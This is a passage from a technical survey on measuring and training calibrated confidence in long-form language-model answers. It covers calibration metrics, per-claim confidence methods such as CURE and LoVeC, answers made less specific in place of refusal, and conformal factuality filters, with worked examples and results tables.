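To calculate the *expected calibration error*, researchers group claims into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true:

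calibration error = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. *AUROC*, also called ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a ranking no better than chance.

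The table applies all three to five claims about the chemist, with confidences from three imaginary models.

| Claim | True? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Discovery | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Birthplace | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| First employer | No | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Supervisor | No | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| **Calibration error** | | 0.14 | 0 | 0.37 |
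| **Brier score** | | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.58 | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A gives 0.9 to three of its five claims, and two of those three are true. The gap between confidence and accuracy for these claims is 0.23, which adds 0.14 to the overall calibration error, and the other two claims add nothing to it. Model B has the best calibration error and Brier score, but its confidence values don't show the reader which claims to check. Model C ranks every true claim above every false one, yet a reader with L = 3 would accept all five.

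Model C is the easiest to repair because its confidence values can be relabelled, which wouldn't help Model B. Anyone with enough checked answers could find that the claims Model C gives 0.85 are almost never correct, and replace 0.85 with a value close to zero. Relabelling doesn't change AUROC if it preserves the order of the values.

### Confidence judged by a reader's forecasts

These measures need a number for each claim, but people usually express doubt in words. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead judges a text by the predictions a reader makes from it. A user asks for a paragraph, reads it, and later answers a related question by assigning probabilities to the possible answers. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's probabilities are calibrated, so that about 40% of the answers given a 40% probability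 are right.

The definition covers numbers ("I estimate a 70% chance"), phrases ("I am fairly sure") and lists of alternatives. It also connects confidence to decisions, because a reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the average loss from acting on them.

Training has two stages. First, Llama 2 7B writes several paragraphs in response to the same request, and a stronger model summarises them, using the frequency of each claim to state how confident it is. If 90% of the paragraphs name one musical group and 5% name another, the summary gives roughly those probabilities. Band and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the summaries, so that it learned to write one in a single attempt, without first sampling many paragraphs.

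The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

log(probability that the reader gives to the right answer).

If the paragraph leads the reader to give Leipzig 70% and Berlin 20%, the reward is −0.36 if the answer is Leipzig and −1.61 if it is Berlin. A paragraph that says flatly that the answer is Leipzig gets a reward of 0 if it is right and a penalty with no limit if it is wrong. Human readers would be too slow to assign these probabilities, so two small models replace them. One picks out the candidate answers and the other assigns the probabilities.

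The training questions came from TriviaQA. The test included writing biographies of 500 people, which the model had not been trained to do. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and converted phrases of doubt into probabilities using an earlier study of how people interpret such phrases.

| Biographies | Claims true | Calibration error | Error if every claim were stated flatly |
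|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B trained for factuality | 39.9% | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 7B, first stage | 44.5% | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| Llama 2 7B, both stages | 46.8% | 0.266 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| GPT-4 told to state its uncertainty | 76.0% | 0.210 | 0.240 |

We added the last column. An unhedged claim counts as 100% confident, so the calibration error of a model that never hedges is the share of its claims that are false. Much of the gap between 0.601 and 0.266 therefore comes from expressing any doubt at all. The trained Llama halved the error compared with its own unhedged statements, while GPT-4's hedges removed only about an eighth.

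An error of 0.266 is still large. The error was 0.108 on the trivia questions themselves and 0.342 on biomedical questions. One likely reason is that the reward depended on a single question about each paragraph, whereas the biography test checked every claim. For example, the biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne gives 90% confidence that he won several design awards, including the Loeb Award, which is a prize for business journalism. It also includes the phrase "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", but he was born in South Africa.

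### A score after each sentence

A program can't easily sort or filter claims by phrases like "fairly sure". LoGU's verbal admissions have the same drawback, according to Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*. Their models instead write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model also scores each sentence, and the main part of the reward depends on

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c),

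where c is the model's score and f is the checker's, both divided by 10. If sentences of a certain kind are true with probability q, the average reward for them is highest when c = q. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*, and it is what a model needs in order to learn 0.1 for guesses that are right one time in ten.

The rule rewards a false sentence with a score of 0 as much as a true one with a score of 10, so Zhang and colleagues add smaller rewards for things like informativeness. The reader may still get an answer with as many errors as before, but with low scores beside them.

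They also tried preference training. The two answers in each pair contain exactly the same sentences, but the preferred answer has the checker's scores and the other has random wrong scores. LoGU lacks pairs this strict. The training signal is coarse, though, because if the right score is 10, the training treats a 9 as just as wrong as a 0.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method improves calibration on three question sets with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and runs 20 times as fast as methods that compare many sampled answers. They also compared models by having each one score the same fixed text, because a model could otherwise look well calibrated just by writing easier sentences.

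A confidence score for each sentence is still coarse, because one sentence can mix true and false claims. If a sentence names the chemist's birthplace, university and spouse and has a score of 7 out of 10, the reader can't tell that only the spouse is in doubt.

### CURE: confidence first, then claims

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, attach a confidence to each claim. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about what it might include, then list the claims, each with a number between 0 and 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in four steps:

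1. *Format.* The model drafts answers in the required form, and VeriScore checks the claims on the web. A larger Llama model then rewrites the confidences, to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Liu and Wang fine-tune the small model on 2,987 of these corrected answers.
2. *Usable claims.* Reinforcement learning rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning before them.
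3. *Confidence.* The model writes four answers to each prompt, and the larger model corrects the confidences in the one with the worst Brier score. Preference training favours the corrected version, which keeps the same claims and changes only the numbers and the reasoning about them.
4. *Factuality.* Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. The reward applies only to the tokens that state the claims, and a mask keeps it away from the tokens that express confidence.

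When the model is in use, the system drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8. It then prompts the model to write the remaining claims as prose, with its confidence value after each one.

The reward in the last step is

Σ (z − ε),

where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and ε is a fixed charge per claim. A true claim therefore earns 1 − ε and a false one costs ε, as in Terven and colleagues' threshold rule, so a claim pays only when its probability of being true exceeds ε. In the main runs ε is 0.6, which is equivalent to L = 1.5, the same penalty as in Kang and colleagues' reward. At ε = 0 the model loses nothing by guessing. At ε = 1 even a true claim earns nothing, and Liu and Wang found that answers did become overcautious at that setting.

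They train confidence and factuality separately because a combined reward failed. When they added a Brier term to the reward, about 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. Most claims were true by then, so high confidence was usually safe, and differences in reward between whole answers depended mainly on which claims they contained. The combined reward also favors adding claims, even false ones. It is Σ (z + 1 − (z − c)² − ε), where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model honestly states its confidence, a claim with probability p of being true adds 1 + p² − ε on average, which is positive for any ε below 1. At ε = 0.6, even a certainly false claim given a confidence of 0 would add 0.4.

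### What CURE gains on biographies

| Llama-3.1-8B on biographies | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.691 |
| L2RF, a rival method | 47.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| CURE after step 1 | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.395 | 0.620 |
| CURE after step 2 | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 |
| CURE after step 3 | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 |
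| CURE after step 4 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.676 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 39.9% on biographies. This is relative to L2RF, which rewards factuality without confidence values and scored 47.1 to CURE's 65.9. In percentage points, CURE gained 18.8 over L2RF and 20.2 over the base model.

Step 3, whose training pairs differ only in confidence, produced 15.5 of the 20.2 points gained over the base model. The factuality reward in step 4 added only 1.2 points. Liu and Wang suggest that learning calibrated confidence also improves the facts a model generates. A simpler explanation is that better confidence values help the 0.8 filter drop false claims, which raises accuracy even if the model generates the same claims as before. Reporting accuracy with and without the filter after each step would show which explanation is right.

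Part of the gain may also come from how claims are counted. VeriScore extracts the other models' claims from their prose, while CURE's claims come directly from its own list.

The confidences themselves got worse on biographies. Calibration error rose from 0.124 in the base model to 0.189 in CURE, and the other two measures also got slightly worse. CURE's Brier score of 0.268 is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every claim a confidence of 0.5. CURE writes its confidences, while Liu and Wang calculated the base model's from its token probabilities. They attribute the base model's good calibration to its low accuracy and uniformly low confidence, and regard AUROC as the more informative measure. But uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the base model's is 0.691, so its token probabilities separated true claims from false ones about as well as CURE's written confidences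 did.

The results are better on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce errors. AUROC rose from 0.541 for the base model to 0.667, and calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136. The 16.0% gain in AUROC reported in the abstract is again relative, this time to LitCab, a calibration method that scored 0.575.

Preference training may explain why CURE ranks claims reasonably well but gives poor probabilities. It trains the model to prefer the corrected confidences to the original ones, and the corrections push confidences towards the extremes. Unlike a proper scoring rule, it does not make 0.1 the best answer for a guess that is right one time in ten. A reader who takes CURE's 0.8 literally would expect at least four in five of the remaining claims to be true. If the 65.9% describes the claims that pass the filter, only about two in three are true, and the biography still scores below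 a blank refusal at L = 3.

For recall, Liu and Wang used FactRBench, which has a list of reference claims for each question. They plot recall against accuracy for various settings of ε and the filter. CURE's curve lies above both the base model and L2RF, and they describe its recall as competitive with the base model's. However, the plot combines recall on FactRBench with the average accuracy on three other datasets, so it doesn't show how many true facts a biography loses. It does show the practical benefit of having a number for each claim, which is that a user can raise or lower the filter without retraining. (Conformal filtering sets a cut-off like this with a statistical guarantee.)

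### Marks in the reasoning

*Only Say What You Know* applies a similar idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but uses marks instead of probabilities. Its method, Calibration-Aware Generation, checks the claims in each reasoning step with VeriScore and marks the step "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a cut-off. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only facts from the reliable steps. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the marks and the shortened answer, but the reader sees only the answer.

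A true step gains u₁ and a false one loses u₂, so the paper's ideal cut-off for the probability that a step is true is again L/(1 + L), where L = u₂/u₁. The paper shows that if the score used in place of this probability is never off by more than δ, the average loss per step is at most (u₁ + u₂)δ. But the score in training is the share of claims that turned out to be supported, which isn't a probability. If a step makes one claim with a 50% chance of being right, the score is 1 if the guess is lucky and 0 otherwise, so δ is 0.5 and the guarantee is weak.

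A cut-off of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. At 0.4, a step with two supported claims out of five counts as reliable. Such a lenient cut-off makes sense because the researchers were trying to raise F1@K, and adding a claim tends to raise that score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score.

The study compares this approach with abstention training, which teaches a model to refuse whole questions. In the table, "count" is the paper's measure of helpfulness, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 100%.

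| Biographies | Precision: before | Precision: refusals | Precision: marks | Count: before | Count: refusals | Count: marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 33.1% | 52.2% | 60.7% | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.7% | 18.7% | 45.6% | 65.2% | 29.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.8% | 25.9% | 48.4% | 64.4% | 44.7% | 67.1% |

Refusals seem to lower precision, probably because a refused biography counts as zero here, whereas FActScore leaves it out. Counting it as zero exaggerates the harm, but refusals do reduce the number of supported claims. The marks raised precision for all three models and reduced the number of supported claims for only one.

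The count ignores supported claims beyond K, so it can miss losses. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, yet its average count over five datasets fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. Some of the deleted text was surely false or empty, but the answers could also have lost true claims beyond K without affecting the count.

An ablation tested the marks and the shortened answers separately. On biographies, Qwen3-14B had an F1@K of 43.5 before training. Training on the original answers with marks raised it to 46.5, shortened answers without marks raised it to 48.1, and shortened answers with marks raised it to 54.7. So the marks improve the score beyond what cleaner training text does. The researchers also flipped marks at random while the model was writing its answers. Answers got longer when unreliable steps were marked reliable and shorter in the opposite case, which is good evidence that the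 model uses the marks when it writes.

### Recognising false claims

All of these methods depend on a model's ability to tell its true claims from its false ones. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* tested this by splitting models' answers into claims and asking each model whether its own claims were correct. *Self-Known* is the percentage of supported claims that the model judges correct, and *Self-Unknown* is the percentage of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect.

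Even the strongest models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, fell short of a perfect Self-Known score. Their Self-Unknown scores were well above zero, so they rejected some of the false claims they had just made. This is encouraging for filtering, because a model can sometimes catch an error by checking the claim again. However, models with higher Self-Unknown scores were less factual overall, so a high score may partly reflect how readily a model writes claims it would reject on a second look. These models are more than two years old, and the exact scores probably don't apply to current ones.

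Both scores matter when filtering out false claims. Suppose half of a biography's 40 claims are true, and a model scores 90% on Self-Known and 30% on Self-Unknown. Dropping every claim the model rejects leaves 18 true claims and 14 false ones, so precision rises only from 50% to 56%. For yes-or-no judgements, AUROC is the average of the two scores, which is 0.60 in this example.

More recently, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* tested more than 50 models on its benchmark, SALT. Confidence scores were reasonably good at identifying which lines of an answer were wrong, but were largely unreliable for ranking the smallest units within a line. If this holds for biographies, a model's scores might flag the sentence about the chemist's career as risky without identifying the employer as the problem. Coarse scores like LoVeC's may then be more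 trustworthy than CURE's finer ones, although they give the reader less detail.

The same study found that step-by-step reasoning made answers more accurate but made confidence less useful for ranking them. This is a concern for CURE and Calibration-Aware Generation, which both rely on reasoning, though both also train the confidence or the marks directly. SALT's tasks are generated by a program and are quite unlike biographies, so neither result necessarily carries over.

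### Errors in the truth labels

Most long-form tests, unlike SALT, depend on fallible judges, and even modest labelling errors distort the measures. Suppose half of the claims are true and a checker mislabels 10% of them at random. A perfect ranking would then have a measured AUROC of 0.90. Claims to which a well-calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.95 would be labelled true only 86% of the time, so the model would look overconfident.

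VeriScore wrongly rejects claims far more often than it wrongly accepts them. If the error rates from Amatya and colleagues' audit applied to CURE's biographies, about 76% of the claims would be true, compared with the measured 66%. If CURE's confidences are too high overall, as they seem to be, this gap could account for about half of its calibration error. The audit was small and covered other models, so these estimates are rough.

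The labels also affect training. CURE is trained to predict whether a web search will support a claim, so if few pages mention the chemist's real medal, the claim about it would get low confidence even if the model reliably gets it right.

### How readers use the numbers

Direct evidence on readers is scarce. Band and colleagues had crowdworkers read paragraphs on trivia topics and assign probabilities to possible answers.

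| Paragraphs from Llama 2 7B | Reader's top answer right | Calibration error of the reader's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for factuality | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| With confidence, first stage | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| With confidence, both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Readers chose the right answer about equally often with all three kinds of paragraph. When the paragraph included statements of confidence, the probabilities readers gave were much closer to how often they were right, which shows that people can use such statements to make sensible forecasts.

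But they had instructions to ignore what they already knew about the answer. An ordinary reader combines the text with their own knowledge, and may skip the numbers or treat 0.7 as a yes. In the user studies of coloured highlights, people liked the highlights and found answers easier to check, but this doesn't show that they ended up with fewer false beliefs.

A better test would split readers into three groups and give them biographies with calibrated confidence values, with the same values shuffled among the claims, or with no values. Each reader could look up a few claims before deciding which to accept. If the calibrated values help, readers who see them should look up more of the false claims and accept fewer of them than the other two groups. The shuffled version matters because precise-looking numbers could increase trust even when they carry no information.

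## Less specific statements in place of refusal

A model can also know only part of a single fact, and dropping or flagging the whole claim then fails to convey the part it knows. If asked repeatedly for the chemist's date of birth, it might give many different days but almost always a year in the 1910s. Suppose its confidence is 0.35 for 14 March 1912, 0.70 for the year 1912, 0.95 for the 1910s and 0.99 for the 20th century. The table shows the score for each possible reply with L = 3, which sets the cut-off at 0.75.

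| Reply | Chance of being right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1912 | 0.35 | −1.6 |
| 1912 | 0.70 | −0.2 |
| The 1910s | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| The twentieth century | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Refusal | none | 0 |

A refusal gives the reader no information. The full date is wrong 65% of the time, and although the year is right in about half of those cases, the reader can't tell which part of the date to trust. The decade's chance of being right is above the cut-off, and the reader can use the decade to work out that she was probably a student in the 1930s.

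A question with only one part can still be partly answerable, at some levels of detail but not others. Labeling a fact as either known or unknown hides this. Under Gekhman and colleagues' exact matching, a model that always gives the right year but the wrong day would count as not knowing the date at all.

### Grading answers at several levels of detail

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, introduced a grading method that credits correct but less specific answers. They noticed that ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for the economist Mark Bils, all in 1958. None was his actual birthday, 1 December 1958, so an ordinary grader would mark all three wrong, although "1958" would have been right.

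Their setting, GRANOLA QA, gives each question a list of correct answers from most to least specific. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. A reply is accurate if it matches any answer on the list. Its informativeness is

e^(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is the position of the matching answer and λ controls how quickly coarser answers lose value. Yona and colleagues built 12,452 such questions by giving a language model short Wikidata descriptions and asking it for coarser versions of each answer. They checked 124 questions by hand and found no false answers, but about 6% of the examples were trivial, such as "a music label" in reply to a question about which music label represents a singer.

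They also proposed DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), a method for producing coarser answers. It samples several answers and prompts a model for the most specific reply consistent with all of them, or "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common. With DRAG, the three birthdays for Bils become "1958". The table gives approximate results for PaLM 2-M, a Google model. We calculated the first column from the other three.

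| Method | Right, most specific level | Right, coarser level | "IDK" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 45% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Prompts that allow "IDK" | 39% | 5% | 20% | 36% |
| DRAG | 37% | 20% | 7% | 36% |

DRAG makes about as many errors as the prompts that allow "IDK", but it replaces most of the refusals with true, coarser answers.

With DRAG, the larger PaLM 2-L gave far fewer exact answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones, but its accuracy fell much less when correct answers at any level of detail were counted. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have less specific knowledge of rare subjects. Some of this apparent knowledge may be guesswork, since, as they acknowledge, a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name. A guess that is usually right is still useful to a reader, but it makes the score a less reliable measure of what the model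 has learned.

### Rewriting single claims

Selective Abstraction, the method that *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* introduced in February 2026 and has since revised, applies the same idea to long answers. The model edits its own text:

1. It writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a threshold θ, it writes a series of less specific versions, each of which follows from the one before. A date might go from 3 March 1920 to March 1920, 1920, the 1920s and the twentieth century.
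4. It gives each version a confidence and keeps the most specific one above θ. If none qualifies, it drops the claim.
5. It joins the remaining statements into prose.

With θ = 75, the chemist's biography would say that she was born in the 1910s.

The researchers measure the result in two ways. *Risk* is the share of claims that an automatic checker can't support from Wikipedia, or one minus precision. *Coverage* is the information in the edited answer divided by the information in the original. To measure the information in a claim, they count how many things of the same kind it could describe:

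information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that kind)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0.

Raising θ lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting risk against coverage for every θ gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. The researchers tested five models on 183 biographies from FActScore and 76 LongFact questions. The table shows the areas, multiplied by 100, for their method and for deleting every claim below the threshold.

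| Model | Biographies: delete | Biographies: rewrite | LongFact: delete | LongFact: rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Rewriting beat deletion in all ten comparisons. It reduced the area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. The advantage doesn't seem to depend on using the models' stated confidence. When the researchers used token probabilities instead for gpt-oss-120b's biographies, rewriting still reduced the area by 27%.

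The decision to rewrite matters more than the series of versions. In another baseline, the model revises each doubtful claim in one step, and Selective Abstraction's average advantage over it was only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact. One result is also unreliable, because the paper reports an 11% improvement for gpt-oss-20b on biographies but a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 23%, which does not include 11%.

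Users can also choose a target risk and let a procedure find θ from a sample of checked answers. Over repeated trials that used 30% of the prompts as the sample, the average risk was close to the target.

### True but useless

The method can produce statements that are true but uninformative. In one of the paper's examples, gpt-oss-20b writes a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims are unsupported. At θ = 75, his exact date of birth becomes "the 1890s", which is correct, but the text still gives his birthplace as St. Paul, Minnesota (he was born in New York). At θ = 98, the invented date of death becomes "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Only 17% of the claims are unsupported at this setting, but 82% of the measured information is gone.

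The researchers addressed this objection with a blinded comparison of 100 pairs of original and edited answers. Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, judged which answer would be more useful to the person who asked. The majority picked the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human annotator also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority on 25.

The results varied greatly across the models, each tested on 20 pairs. The edited answers won 18 to 0 for gpt-oss-120b but lost 12 to 3 for GPT-5.2, which had the largest relative improvement in the previous table. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2's original answers were often about as correct as the edited ones and more detailed. If so, rewriting may help less as models make fewer errors. The test also leaves out deletion, so it can't show whether a vague claim serves readers better than no claim.

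### What a decade is worth

The per-part rule gives every true claim one point, so in the first table "the twentieth century" beats "the 1910s". Choosing between them requires a value for each level of detail. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, base this value on how far an answer narrows the possibilities. For dates, they treat a span of 1,000 years as no information and a single day as full information:

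value = log(1,000 / w) / log(1,000 × 365),

where w is the length of the answer's time span in years. If a true answer earns this value, g, and a false one loses L, answering beats refusing only when the confidence is above L/(L + g).

| Answer | Value g | Confidence needed when L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 0.75 |
| Year | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Century | 0.18 | 0.94 |

The decade is now the best reply in the example, with an average score of 0.19 against 0.15 for the century. But a vaguer claim needs more confidence to be worth making, because it gains fewer points when true and loses as many when false. Selective Abstraction uses the same threshold at every level, so at θ = 75 it would keep a decade with a confidence of 0.8, which scores worse than a refusal on this scale.

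Other scales can give different results. GRANOLA's scale depends on how many levels the list has. Adding "March 1912" between the day and the year would move "1912" down a place and lower its value, although the answer hadn't changed. The choice of λ also matters. On the PaLM 2-M figures, DRAG provides more information than ordinary answers only if a coarser answer is worth more than about half as much as an exact one.

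Selective Abstraction's scale depends on Wikidata, which covers some kinds of people far better than others. To check the scale, the researchers compared 500 of its coverage scores with estimates by an AI system that could search the web, and 100 with estimates by a person. The correlation was 0.75 for the AI system and 0.80 for the person, with average errors of 0.14 and 0.11. These errors are at least as large as the 0.11 difference between "born in London" and "born in England", so the scale is more reliable for comparing whole answers than for measuring a single change in specificity.

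Coverage also counts the information in false claims. The 68% of information that Cukor's biography keeps at θ = 75 includes the wrong birthplace, so coverage does not measure completeness.

### Facts without a coarser form

Dates and places have natural levels of detail, but names often don't. The model could replace the name of the chemist's supervisor with "a German chemist" or "a chemist", but most readers could have guessed "a chemist". GRANOLA's answers for who wrote *The Adding Machine* go from "Elmer Rice" to "an American playwright" to "a playwright", and the last has the same weakness. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without knowing whom or what the question is about. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether the chemist ever married, has no useful intermediate level.

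Selective Abstraction drops a claim when no version passes the threshold, and its prompt tells the model to stop before a version becomes trivial. In a manual check of 582 rewriting steps, 96% produced a claim that was less specific than the previous version and followed from it. The check tested only whether the steps were logically sound, not whether the claims were still informative, so "Cukor was an older adult" would pass if he lived to an old age.

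For a name, it may be more useful to give two candidates ("either Fischer or Haber") or to admit not knowing it. Ellinger and Groh's evaluation can't give credit for two candidates, because it doesn't score answers that offer alternatives.

### Training models to choose the level of detail

Selective Abstraction takes extra time because it edits an answer after the model has written it. For ten biographies, the average time per answer rose from 109 to 281 seconds with gpt-oss-120b, and from 8.5 to 80 seconds with gpt-oss-20b. A model trained to choose the right level of detail from the start would avoid this delay. Yona and colleagues suggested such training in 2024, and Ellinger and Groh have since tried it on short questions.

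They asked four models for the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 prominent people, and sampled 20 answers to each question. The training target is the most specific value that at least 16 answers share. If the samples matched the confidences in the chemist example, 7 answers would agree on the day, 14 on the year and 19 on the decade, so the target would be the decade. If the answers don't agree at any level, the target is "I don't know". Because the targets depend only on agreement, a consistent error also becomes a target. Ellinger and Groh added other kinds of training questions from GRANOLA's dataset. For these, they chose the level at which the model could pick out the right answer from 20 wrong ones.

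The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, on people who weren't in the training data. A right answer earns the value of its level, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal scores 0. "One level" means cutting the untrained model's answers to a single level, such as the year. The researchers chose that level after seeing which one scored best on the test.

| Model | Dates: untrained | Dates: one level | Dates: trained | Places: untrained | Places: one level | Places: trained |
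|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Most of the untrained models would have scored higher by refusing every question, but after training all four scored above zero. For Ministral and Qwen, training clearly beat giving every answer at the same level of detail, which suggests they learned to vary the detail from question to question. Gemma, the largest model, did better on dates when the researchers cut its answers to the year than when they trained it, and training made it slightly worse on places. DRAG also beat training on places for Ministral, Qwen and Gemma, though it needs 20 samples for every question.

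On types of question not used in training, all four models gave less specific answers more often when the untrained model's confidence was low. Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36%. But when Ellinger and Groh compared the trained and untrained models, ranking a right answer above a refusal and a refusal above an error, the untrained model won 47% of the time and the trained one 14%. In 916 of the untrained model's 1,103 wins, it had refused to answer and the trained model had given a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring only 16 matching answers out of 20 may have encouraged this, but they didn't test other thresholds.

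In the same comparison, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained, because a true but uninformative answer beats both a refusal and an error.

We found no model trained on such targets for long answers. Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model came close, but it rewarded true claims without specifying how detailed they should be. Developers could adapt LoGU's or HALT's training data by replacing each rejected claim with its most specific version that is true and consistent across samples, and deleting the claim only if that version is trivial.

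## Dependent claims and the reliability of the whole answer

If a biography makes ten independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a penalty of L = 3, the per-part rule would keep all ten claims, and nine would be right on average. That suits a reader who can use each fact separately, but an editor who printed such biographies without checking them would publish at least one error in about two out of three.

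The 35% figure assumes that the ten claims are independent. If the claims in each biography were either all true or all false, 90% of the biographies would be flawless. If every biography had exactly one false claim, none would be flawless. A model tends to get facts about the same person right or wrong together, so the real figure is probably above 35%. The average is nine true claims per biography in all these cases, whether the errors are spread over many biographies or concentrated in a few.

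### When one mistake spoils the rest

Suppose two chemists share a name and a user asks a model for a biography of one of them. The model picks the right chemist 92% of the time, and each of the biography's ten claims is then 98% likely to be true. If it picks the wrong one, all ten claims are false of the chemist the user meant. Overall, each claim is about 90% likely to be true. The chance that the whole biography is correct is 75%, and the chance that nothing in it is true is 8%, compared with one in ten billion if the claims were independent. D-FActScore can catch a biography that merges two people, but a consistent biography of the wrong chemist could pass it.

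Two-step questions create a different problem. Suppose a user asks where the chemist's doctoral supervisor was born. The model assigns a 30% probability to the supervisor being Fritz Haber and a 99% probability to Haber having been born in Breslau. A filter with a cut-off of 0.75 deletes "Her supervisor was Fritz Haber" and keeps "Fritz Haber was born in Breslau". The remaining sentence is true and looks like an answer, but Breslau has only about a 30% chance of being the right answer. With L = 3, giving it has an expected score of 4 × 0.3 − 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should refuse.

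### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a filter that controls how often a whole answer contains an error. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases so that a prediction holds at a chosen rate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of calibration questions, split them into claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
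2. Score every claim. The score that worked best counts how often the claim reappears in five other answers to the same question.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true.
4. Sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With n answers and a permitted error rate of α, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below the chosen cut-off, and join the rest into prose.

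Suppose the chemist's biography is one of the calibration answers, and its claims score 5 for her university, 4 for her birthplace, 3 for her first employer, 2 for her discovery and 0 for her supervisor. The employer and the supervisor are wrong, so the cut-off for this answer has to be just above 3, which also removes the true claim about her discovery.

With 99 calibration answers and a permitted error rate of 10%, the filter uses the 90th cut-off. A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which nobody has measured. If the new question comes from the same pool as the others, that value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th cut-off, in which case every claim that the filter keeps is true. In general,

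1 − α ≤ P(every kept claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

which gives 90% to 91% here. The upper limit needs some extra conditions, such as no tied cut-offs.

The guarantee doesn't require the claims to be independent. Each calibration answer supplies one cut-off, so the data already reflect any tendency for errors to occur together. The method assumes that people can judge the truth of each claim without considering the others, though later papers often describe it as treating claims independently. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) multiplies claim probabilities, as in the 35% calculation, but only to derive an ideal rule for comparison.

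Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4, using 50 questions of each kind and labelling the claims themselves. The figures below are approximate.

| Questions | Answers with no false claim: before | After | Claims removed |
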